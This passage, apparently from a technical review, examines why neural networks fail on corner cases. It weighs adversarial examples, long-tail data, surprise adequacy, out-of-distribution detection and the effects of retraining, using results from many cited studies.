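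The new network classified 63.3 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. In a harder version, the researchers chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that every altered dog, for example, had the same wrong label. The visible content of the pictures now consistently matched the wrong class, but the network still got 43.7 percent right. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also applies to ordinary pictures.

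Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of features that people can recognise. He calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 percent accuracy, which is a substantial correction but leaves most of the accuracy unexplained.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial inputs designed to fool one network while ten others with the same design kept giving the right answer. These inputs fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for a standard attack. He then repeated the harder version of the experiment. A network trained on his inputs got 2.5 percent of ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7 percent for one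 trained on inputs from the standard attack in his set-up. The network therefore learned nothing useful about the classes from his alterations, each of which exploited a quirk of one particular set of weights.

Nakkiran also created such a quirk on purpose. He made 10,000 pictures that were either all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple rule could tell the two kinds apart under almost any attack. After a single pass through the data, a network was also robust. But once it had trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, a tiny alteration changed its answer on nearly every test picture. Memorising the wrong labels caused the damage, so an engineer could prevent it by correcting the data or stopping the training early.

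In a response published with his article, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that some adversarial inputs are bugs in this sense. They said they had meant only that fixing the bugs would not eliminate the problem, not that all adversarial inputs come from useful features.

### The dispute since 2019

Later work has questioned what the hidden patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argued that the patterns are not useful outside training on labelled pictures.

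Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial examples arise from how a network represents features. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Usually few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm. But if a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 50 others, an attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 shifts it by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They write that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

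Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to count the two kinds. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If those outputs barely changed, they counted the input as a bug. By their loosest threshold, about 40 percent of successful attacks were bugs when changes were limited to 3 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, but only 0.2 percent were when the limit was 8 steps. Attacks that are allowed larger changes apparently use the features, which gives some support to both sides of the 2019 dispute.

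They then kept the data but trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. This cut the share of bugs at 3 steps from about 40 to 16 percent, so this weakness depends on more than the dataset. But the network still resisted only 7.5 percent of attacks, up from 3.7 percent, because its useful but brittle features were as easy to manipulate as before.

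Brittle features can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared ordinary networks with ones trained to resist attacks. On one set of tissue pictures, the ordinary network scored 88.6 percent and the resistant one 76.1 percent. When the researchers degraded the pictures with noise, blur and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.9 percent and the resistant one to 45.8 percent. In four of the five datasets, the ordinary network did better on the original pictures and the resistant one did better on the degraded pictures. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels and the changes were artificial, so hospital images might give different results.

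Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such errors in unaltered photographs. On 2,140 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, an ordinary network was wrong and an attack-resistant one was right. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network on up to 31.8 percent of these. Trimming 2 percent from the edges removed 738 pictures from this group but added 873 others, so it mostly changed which pictures failed.

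Zhang and colleagues conclude that brittle features mislead the ordinary network. That may be so, but the size of the group is weak evidence for it, because any two imperfect networks will produce a group of pictures on which one is wrong and the other right. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two networks that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16 percent of ImageNet test pictures. Zhang and colleagues' other result bears more directly on the data view. When they repeated the comparison with different architectures, the groups had little in common. The overlap, which is the number of pictures in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was typically below 0.15. For example, two groups of 2,140 pictures that share 500 have an overlap of 0.13. All the networks classified the same pictures, so which ones became corner cases depended heavily on the model.

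### Outputs that nobody specified

One detector for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users marked a person in an advertisement on a car as a real person. The picture does show a person, so whether this is an error depends on what the detector is for. A car should not brake for a picture of a person, but a program that blurs faces in street photographs perhaps should blur the face in the advertisement.

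If nobody has decided whether a person printed on an advertisement counts as a person, collecting more advertisements will not help. Suppose the instructions tell labellers to mark every person, and half of them mark printed people while the other half do not. The best prediction for such a picture is a probability of 0.5, however many more pictures the same people label. Somebody has to write the missing rule before the network can learn it from the labels. A network whose only classes are "car" and "motorcycle" has no correct output for a three-wheeler until its builders add a class or decide which existing class three-wheelers belong to.

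The wrong-behaviour definition cannot settle these cases, because no rule yet defines the correct output. That rule has to come first, though engineers may then still need new labels and another round of training. This order also mattered for the carmakers whose emergency braking was not designed for crossing vehicles.

### What the sensor never captured

Some inputs, like the blurred shape at dusk, lack the detail the network needs. Sometimes the camera records that detail, but a program discards it before the picture reaches the network. Suppose a camera records 20 pixels per degree. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 200 metres away spans about 0.14 degrees, or nearly 3 pixels. If a program shrinks each picture to a quarter of its width to save time, she spans less than one pixel. More training pictures would help little here, as with the program that trimmed long trailers, but changing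 the program that shrinks the pictures might help.

Sometimes no camera would be enough, such as when a child is hidden behind a parked trailer. A second sensor in another place might detect the child. Otherwise the car has to slow down near parked trailers, which a programmer can write as an ordinary rule. Data could help estimate how often children step out, which would inform the choice of speed, but it could not show whether a child is there now.

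### Better-chosen data

Supporters of the data view can reply that fixing these failures requires different data rather than more of the same. They are right about the ruler. If engineers collect pictures in which rulers are equally common in both diagnoses, the missing ruler no longer changes the odds, and the lesion's probability returns to 75 percent. Training on pixelated pictures would very likely make the 50 ImageNet networks perform better and more alike on pixelated tests. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on degraded pictures could have narrowed the gap they found. D'Amour and colleagues also say that underspecification often arises because the training distribution contains too little information to rule out the wrong features.

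This reply works when an engineer can name the shortcut, say which data would break it, and check the result after retraining. Finding the shortcut is often the hard part. The people who trained the lesion network did not notice the rulers at first. Houben and colleagues also write that training data cannot realistically be large enough to capture all situations.

Adversarial inputs offer a harder test of the reply. Ilyas and colleagues used an attack-resistant network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that they contained mainly the features which that network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave a fairly robust network, and they concluded that vulnerability is also a property of the dataset. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger attacks:

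| Training | Accuracy under changes of up to 3 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt pictures | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The rebuilt dataset helped against weak attacks but barely helped against stronger ones. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had again learned brittle features, even though the pictures were meant to exclude them. Another way of rebuilding the pictures might work better, but this result is evidence against the idea that the dataset alone determines what a network learns.

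Adversarial training, which did much better, is hard to classify. At each step, the computer alters the training pictures to fool the current network, then trains the network on them. This is at least as much a change to the training procedure as to the data. A supporter of the data view could call the altered pictures new data, but nobody could have collected them beforehand, because they depend on the network's weights at that step.

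The reply becomes unfalsifiable when "better-chosen data" means whatever data would have prevented the error. A large network can memorise almost any labelled picture, so some dataset would nearly always have corrected a given mistake, even if only by including the same picture with the right label. Someone who also counts a new rule for labelling posters, or readings from a new sensor, as better data can extend the claim to the remaining cases.

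The opposing view can go wrong in the same way, since after any failure someone can say that a better architecture would have avoided it. Either claim becomes testable if an engineer names the change in advance and compares it with an alternative of similar cost. For the lesion network, an engineer could compare training on a thousand new photographs with using a short program to crop out the rulers.

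## Whether errors fall where training data are thin

If corner cases are gaps in the training data, a network should fail far more often where the data are thin than where they are plentiful, and networks trained on the same data should fail on much the same inputs. People who blame the model or the specification can accept that thin regions are risky, but they also expect many errors on familiar inputs and different errors from different networks. People who treat corner cases as bugs can accept either result, because they define a bug by its output, wherever it occurs.

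*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates errors that arise because engineers could not collect enough data from errors that arise from a network's structure or training. One network can make both kinds. As an example of the second kind, the paper describes a network that never learned a particular traffic sign because its engineers had picked the training settings with the best overall score.

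The answer also depends on whether an experiment measures the error rate in thin regions or the share of all errors that fall there. Suppose 1 percent of road pictures come from thin regions, and a network gets 30 percent of those wrong but only 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 pictures it makes 300 errors in thin regions and 990 elsewhere. The network is then 30 times as likely to get a picture from a thin region wrong, yet more than three-quarters of its errors are on well-covered inputs. Finding either number requires measuring how thin a region is without looking at the errors, which is difficult.

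### Surprise adequacy

*Corner case data description and detection* relies on surprise adequacy, a measure that *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced. The tester records the outputs of the units in one layer of the network as a list of numbers, a(x), for the new input and for every training example. The distance-based version is then

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x₁)‖ / ‖a(x₁) − a(x₂)‖

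where x₁ is the training example of the same class whose activity is closest to that of x, and x₂ is the example of any other class closest to x₁. If x has no label, its class has to be the one the network gave it. Suppose a network reads a scrawled digit as a 4. The nearest training 4 is at a distance of 6, and the nearest other digit to that 4, a 9, is at a distance of 10, so the score is 0.6. A neat 4 at a distance of 1 from the same example would score 0.1.

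Ouyang and colleagues tried three modifications. The one they recommend measures both distances from the new input, x, and replaces each single neighbour with the centre of a small group, so that one odd training example close to x cannot make x look ordinary. They tested it on handwritten digits and on photographs of metal castings, some of them defective. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for the network's last layer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified picture scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, so guessing gives 0.5.

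| Test pictures | Misclassified | Original measure | Modified measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 83 of 10,000 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Metal castings | About 15 of 715 | 0.799 | 0.991 |

On the castings, the average misclassified picture ranked below about 140 of the 700 correctly classified ones with the original measure, and below about six with the modified one. The modified measure would save an inspector a lot of work, but there were only 15 errors, so a few odd pictures could change the score considerably.

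The result is little evidence about regions where training data are thin. Ouyang and colleagues counted only misclassified pictures as corner cases, so they tested whether the measure finds errors, not whether it finds rare inputs. Because the measure is a ratio, density largely cancels out. If every distance in the example were ten times as large, as it might be in a much emptier region, the scrawled digit would still score 0.6. A high score mainly means that the input lies near the network's boundary between two classes. In the last layer, this means roughly that the network almost gave another answer.

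Their test on adversarial inputs supports the same conclusion. Four standard attacks altered the digits too slightly for a person to notice, but the modified measure still picked out the misclassified ones, with an AUC between 0.923 and 0.992. The altered images were nearly identical to ordinary digits, and the training set contained 60,000 of those.

A likelihood-based version of surprise adequacy fits a smooth distribution to the network's activity on the training examples and, as *MetaSel* (2025) explains, treats inputs with a low likelihood as surprising. This is closer to what the data view requires, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test it, and it too depends on the network's activity. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, reproduced some of the original results on handwritten digits and found that surprise adequacy can be highly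 sensitive to the randomness of training, whereas a measure of the data alone would not change when a network is retrained on the same data.

### Unfamiliar streets

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by its low probability under the training data, and they estimated that probability, though again from activity inside a network. They trained on the clear-weather streets of Cityscapes, then tested whether a smooth distribution fitted to the training pictures could tell familiar streets from others. The AUC was at least 0.99 for Indian roads, artificial rain, real bad-weather and night scenes, and pictures from another driving dataset, but only 0.845 for artificial fog.

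These scores show that a program can recognise unfamiliar streets, but not that a network makes more errors on them. Only the fog experiment compared unfamiliarity with accuracy. Accuracy here is the average overlap, in percent, between the area a network assigns to each class and the true area.

| Fog | Detection AUC | Accuracy of Prior2Former | Accuracy of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.678 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
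| Medium | 0.872 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| Thick | 0.985 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Both networks did worse on more unfamiliar pictures, which is what the data view predicts. But there were only three levels of fog, and fog also hides things, so it would probably lower accuracy even for a network trained on it. In the thickest fog, the detector flagged nearly every picture as unfamiliar, but Prior2Former scored only about 7 points lower than in the lightest fog.

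Schmidt and colleagues also added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles lying on roads, so that both the objects and the weather were unfamiliar. The networks had to mark the obstacles as unknown. At a setting that catches 95 percent of obstacle pixels, U3HS wrongly flagged 26.1 percent of the other pixels in clear weather and 45.4 percent in light fog. Prior2Former wrongly flagged 16.8 and 16.0 percent, and its average precision rose slightly as the fog thickened. The effect of the extra unfamiliarity therefore depends on the network's design.

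A network's uncertainty did not reveal the regions where training data are thin either. U3HS gave a random Indian street image a higher average uncertainty than a random Cityscapes image less than 10 percent of the time. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging over all the pixels. More generally, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance inside a network is the same as being out-of-distribution.

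*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally did less well at detecting a network's errors. This suggests that errors do not coincide with regions where training data are thin, since a good detector of one would then be a good detector of the other.

### Counting the examples

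Researchers can count how often something occurs in the training data instead of using the network to measure them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The language model BLOOM-176B correctly answered 25 percent of questions with 10 such documents and over 55 percent of those with 10,000.

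People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether the documents affect accuracy. For a sample of questions, they deleted every relevant document, about 30 percent of the training text in total, and trained a smaller model with and without those documents. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few because both models already did badly on them.

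That is strong evidence that thin data cause errors, but weaker evidence that they cause most errors. BLOOM still missed roughly four in ten questions that had 10,000 relevant documents, and questions in this test typically had between 100 and 100,000 such documents. So a large share of its errors were probably on well-documented facts.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that connect pictures and text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data and found that performance followed

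accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

If b is 10 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 9,000 pictures. The pattern remained after the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests were removed, so near duplicates do not fully explain it. The line describes averages over concepts of similar frequency, so a model may still do well on some rare concepts.

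In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later tested CLIP, a picture-and-text model, on pairs of objects that never appeared together in its training data. They could predict its accuracy from how often each object appeared individually. A model can therefore handle a combination missing from its training data, provided the individual objects are common there.

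Pairings do matter somewhat. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would produce:

PMI = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

If "dog" and "sofa" each appear in 1 percent of captions and appear together in 0.1 percent, the pairing is ten times as common as chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy rose almost linearly with this ratio (a correlation of 0.97), with a gap of 14 percent between the most and least usual pairings. The two findings are compatible because an unusual pairing can lower accuracy without making failure likely.

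### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Language models have improved greatly since BLOOM, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist in larger models. Recent work has changed the explanation for these failures more than the finding that models fail more often on rare knowledge.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training text, on four-choice questions about the most frequent entities in that text and about entities that appear exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model got 86.5 percent right on the frequent entities and 53.6 percent on those that appear once, and the 32-billion-parameter model got 92.2 and 68.2 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so a single mention was often enough for the models to answer correctly.

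A simple classifier that read the smaller model's internal activity could tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well for rare entities as for frequent ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had stored many rare facts but failed to express them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because internal activity can indicate that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. Still, putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy on rare entities to 63.3 percent without any training, though it did not help the larger model. Missing data therefore did not explain all of the smaller model's errors on rare entities.

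Accuracy was below 45 percent on events after OLMo 2's release, but this figure exaggerates the effect of missing data because Ye and colleagues first removed every question that any of the three tested models could answer in open form. They did this to exclude facts the models might already have known.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 4 million responses by 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested. Their errors were mostly failures to recall stored facts, and these failures were more common for rare facts and for questions that reverse the usual order. Models recalled some of these facts when allowed to reason before answering. A model is still more likely to get a fact wrong when training data on it are thin, but engineers can correct some of these errors without adding data.

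### Errors where examples are plentiful

Wrong labels can make errors more likely as examples accumulate. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small language models on plentiful examples that mixed true and false answers. When the false answers were consistent with one another, the models preferred whichever kind was more common. They preferred the false answer in 53 percent of test pairs when the mixture was even, and in 90 percent when four-fifths of the answers were false. Random mistakes did less damage at the same proportion, so labellers who all misread an instruction the same way are a bigger problem than careless ones.

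Other errors depend on how a model represents what it has learned. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, studied two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, when a model could answer each step separately. They compared the internal activity for the two steps and calculated an interference score:

interference = |cos θ| / 2

where θ is the angle between the two patterns of activity. Patterns at right angles score 0, and patterns 60 degrees apart score 0.25. When they grouped the questions by score, accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell as interference rose (a correlation of −0.855). They had predicted the failures without running a single combined question.

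Lu and colleagues checked whether the training data could explain the link instead, using small models that they trained from scratch on commands such as "jump left twice". Neither the length of a command nor how often its words occurred together explained it. The data still had an indirect effect, because the angles changed with the share of possible commands that the training set covered. Better coverage may therefore reduce interference, even though interference is a fault in the model.

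### Four versions of an easy question

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which differ only in details like names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The main score for a family is the chance that four answers to each question, drawn from those six, are all right:

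family score = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where cⱼ is the number of right answers to question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. If a model is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth, its ordinary accuracy is 96 percent, but its family score is 5/15, or 33 percent.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but had an average family score of 86 percent. Much of that drop occurs because a family score depends on 16 answers, which give a model more chances to fail than one does. The pattern of failures is better evidence of whether errors fall where training data are thin. If a model lacked training data for a kind of question, it should tend to fail the whole family. But for the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had errors on only one question, and the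 model answered the other three correctly every time.

This counts against broad gaps in the training data, but not against narrow ones, because a network may process two questions very differently even when they look alike to a person. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions had 11 in total. Shared gaps in the training data could explain this, but so could something difficult about the picture. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often such questions appear in training.

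One group of errors fits the data view. In 8 percent of wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The altered riddle is rare but resembles a very common one, much as the worker's stop sign resembles the fixed one. However, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position.

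The failure rates do not represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made some model fail. Individual human raters got 90.8 percent of the original questions right and struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

### A real road with a hazard added

*ExceptionDrive* comes closest to a controlled experiment in driving. It tested seven planning systems, which choose a car's path, on 3,181 pairs of scenes. Each pair consists of a real driving scene and a copy into which an image editor has inserted a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind something. The rest of the scene stays almost the same, as do the navigation command and the car's recent history.

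In the edited scenes, the planned path entered the danger zone 78 to 92 percent of the time. The planners usually changed their path in response, but the planner that changed its path most was not the safest. Some swerved the wrong way or not far enough.

Rarity may not explain the planners' failures on hazards. The original scenes contain no hazards, so they give no failure rate for comparison, and a planner that ignored every obstacle would appear to drive well in them. The benchmark also lacks counts of how often each hazard occurs in the planners' training data. Blocked lanes are presumably more common there than damaged road surfaces, so if errors fall where training data are thin, planners should take safer paths around blocked lanes. Of the four planners with separate results for each hazard, two kept a better distance in blocked lanes and two did so around damaged surfaces. The differences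 were mostly small.

The editing could also have impaired the planners' performance. Experimenters could measure this effect by inserting a harmless object of the same size beside the road. To isolate the effect of rarity, they could replace the road collapse with an ordinary stopped car, so that the planner has to make the same manoeuvre around something that appears thousands of times in its training data.

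## What retraining on found cases fixes and what it breaks

The usual response to a corner case is to add the failing input, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrain. Checking that the network then gets that input right is a weak test, since a large network can memorise almost any picture. A good experiment also checks whether the network handles new inputs of the same kind, whether ordinary extra training would have done as well, and whether the network keeps its earlier correct answers. Most published experiments make only some of these checks.

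### The first retraining experiments

Pei and colleagues started with three small networks and a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They added 100 pictures on which DeepXplore had made the networks disagree, labelled each one by majority vote, and retrained for five passes through the data. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected pictures and with 100 adversarial ones. The DeepXplore pictures improved average accuracy by 1 to 3 percent more than either alternative.

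The comparison is fair because every network received the same number of extra pictures, and the gain is surprisingly large for additions that made up less than 0.2 percent of the training set. But the gain is an average, so it doesn't show which failures the retraining corrected. Labelling pictures by majority vote can also make a network worse. If two of the three networks misread a 4 as a 9, the picture gets labelled a 9, and retraining pushes the one correct network towards the same mistake.

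Tian and colleagues retrained one of the steering networks they had tested with DeepTest. They made foggy and rainy versions of pictures from a single recording and added a random 66 percent of these versions to the original training data. They then tested the network on the remaining 34 percent and on the same pictures without the effects.

| Effect added to the test pictures | Mean squared error before | After | Typical error |
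|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | Fell from 10.6 to 7.9 degrees |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | Fell from 9.0 to 6.6 degrees |
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | Fell from 7.9 to 7.5 degrees |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, converted to degrees.

The test was easy because the test pictures came from the same recording as the added ones and had the same synthetic effects. Neighbouring frames in a recording are usually almost identical. With a random split, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours was among the added pictures is 1 − 0.34², or about 88 percent. The retrained network did better with artificial rain (0.07) than without it (0.09), even though such rain can only hide parts of a road. So it had probably learned these particular rainy pictures, at least in part, and not just how to cope with rain.

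Tian and colleagues also had no control network that trained for as long on as many ordinary pictures. Such a control can change the conclusion. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that methods using artificial driving scenes usually give their network twice as many passes through the data as the comparison network. When both networks trained for equally long, the benefit of the artificial scenes became negligible. The paper's own method still kept an advantage under equal training, with artificial pictures making up less than 2 percent of the samples.

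### Driving by the network's output

*A-Eye* has a better control. In a driving simulator, one person steered while seeing only the output of a segmentation network. A second person saw the normal picture and took over when the driving became dangerous. The researchers deliberately used a half-trained network to collect cases quickly, and the second person had to intervene every 3.3 kilometres on average.

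The researchers kept 50 cases involving pedestrians. The last three seconds before each intervention gave 1,500 pictures in total, which replaced 1,500 ordinary ones in the training set. Because the new pictures contained many more pedestrians, the researchers built another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They trained a network fully on each set and tested it on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. Scores are the percentage overlap with the true area, averaged over five repetitions.

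| Training set | Pedestrians in new corner cases | Pedestrians in ordinary scenes | All classes in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Extra pedestrians | 54.0 | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| Corner cases | 56.8 | 53.8 | 75.2 |

Adding corner cases to the training data raised the score on new corner cases by 10.8 points. Adding only extra pedestrians raised it by 8.0, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not require corner cases. In ordinary scenes, the network trained on corner cases recognised pedestrians slightly less well than the one trained on extra pedestrians. The paper's text says that extra pedestrians had no positive effect, but that is true only of the average over all classes.

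The same two people then drove with all three networks without knowing which was which. The average distance between interventions was 13.8 kilometres with the corner-case network, against 7.7 with the ordinary one and 7.5 with the one trained on extra pedestrians. This measure is more meaningful than overlap because it reflects whether a person could drive safely using the network's output. But the three figures are based on 11, 13 and 21 interventions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

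### Generated rare scenes

Near-collisions are rare in recordings of ordinary driving and dangerous to stage, so several groups now generate them. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) began with recorded street scenes that a program had rebuilt as editable 3D models. They put a car on a collision course with the vehicle carrying the cameras, calculated a path that would avoid the crash by swerving or braking, and rendered what the cameras would have seen. They then further trained two planning networks, SparseDrive and UniAD, on a mix of 100 of these scenes and 100 real ones.

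On an independent simulated benchmark, where the car's decisions affect what it sees next, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. UniAD improved only modestly, even though it had become much better at predicting safe paths in generated scenes kept out of training. So the effect of the same training scenes depended heavily on the network.

The retraining also changed more than the data. SparseDrive starts from a fixed set of typical paths, and Theocharous and colleagues extended the set from 18 paths to 27 by adding evasive ones. A planner with no sharp swerve in its set may struggle to learn one from examples alone. SparseDrive's performance peaked after the second of five training passes, and the reported results come from that pass. If the researchers used the benchmark to choose it, the 28.2 percent is somewhat optimistic.

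A dangerous scene is useful for training only if the car can escape it safely. If neither steering nor braking can prevent the crash, the network has no correct response to learn. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trained a driving policy against simulated traffic designed to cause crashes, and got better results when it restricted the attacks to ones the car could survive.

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also automated the search for weak spots. Each round began by selecting the 75 validation scenes on which an object detector did worst. An AI agent then edited similar scenes from the training set by adding objects or changing the weather, and a video generator turned the results into labelled clips for retraining. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score out of 100, reached 45.98, which was 4.09 points above a baseline that used about twice as many generated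 frames. This suggests that choosing the right scenes matters more than generating many of them.

However, Yao and colleagues used the same validation scenes to find the detector's weak spots and to calculate its score. They never edited those scenes or trained on them, but the agent saw pictures of the worst ones and aimed its edits at them. The score could therefore rise even if the detector had not become better at rare scenes in general. Showing general improvement would require testing on scenes that played no part in choosing the edits.

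### Learning the example but not the kind

A patch for February 29 works for every guest because its rule refers only to the date. Retraining adds no such rule, so the network may memorise accidental details of the added pictures, as in the cow and camel task that Bayat and colleagues described, and fail on the next picture of the same kind.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, argue that this is where testing a network differs most from testing a program. A test that reveals a bug in a program is useful without further proof, because a programmer can patch the bug. A test that reveals a network's error is useful only if retraining on it improves the network, so they chose tests by their expected value for retraining. Their measure is

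FOL(x) = ε · ‖slope of the loss at x‖

where ε is the largest change allowed to a picture. It estimates how much further the loss could rise if somebody altered the picture again. With an ε of 0.3 and a slope of 2, the value is 0.6. A value near zero usually means that the alteration has already done about as much damage as it can.

One of their methods took half the pictures from the top of this scale and half from the bottom, and another sampled evenly along it. Across four groups of generated pictures, the two methods improved resistance to attacks by 30 to 85 percent more, on average, than an older method that selected the pictures on which the network was most uncertain. Retraining barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. The largest drop was from 88.8 to 87.1 percent, on photographs of house numbers.

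Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on inputs from a different source, which few such experiments do. They retrained networks on pictures altered by two standard attacks, then tested them on pictures from three testing tools, including DeepXplore. On average, the networks did 19 to 26 percent worse on the tools' pictures than on the attacks'. Even with the better of the two selection methods, a network retrained on CIFAR-10 photographs got only 25 percent of DeepXplore's pictures right, while a digit network got 86 percent right.

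Some of the drop may be because the tools' pictures were harder, but it also suggests that the networks had partly learned to resist the two attacks rather than altered pictures in general. An engineer who trains on fog from a Photoshop filter should therefore test on photographs of real fog, preferably from another city and another camera. If accuracy improves only on the filtered pictures, the added data have fixed those examples but not the corner case.

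### New errors after an update

A retrained network can have higher average accuracy and still fail on inputs that it used to handle. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such an input a negative flip and measure how often it happens:

negative flip rate = (inputs the old network got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

Suppose an engineer tests both versions of a network on 1,000 pictures.

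| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 860 | 40 |
| Old network wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, and the negative flip rate, the share of inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, is 4 percent. The change in accuracy is the share of inputs fixed minus the share broken, so retraining fixed 6 percent. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, the same two-point gain could come from fixing 20 pictures and breaking none, or from fixing 100 and breaking 80.

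Yan and colleagues tested the effect of more data of the same kind by training one network on half the pictures in each ImageNet class and another on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58 to 23.65 percent, but the negative flip rate, the share of all test pictures that the first network got right and the second got wrong, was 3.98 percent. The second network corrected about 8.9 percent of the test pictures, so it introduced roughly four errors for every nine it fixed. A data engine runs this risk in every round of labelling, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures negative flips in networks retrained that way.

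Much of this damage probably had nothing to do with the added pictures. When Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on identical data, the two networks had almost the same error rate (30.24 and 30.29 percent), but 6.44 percent of the test pictures were negative flips, which the first network got right and the second got wrong. Starting from the old network's weights did not prevent negative flips. When they expanded the training set from 500 classes to 1,000, negative flips rose to 8.05 percent of the test pictures from the original 500.

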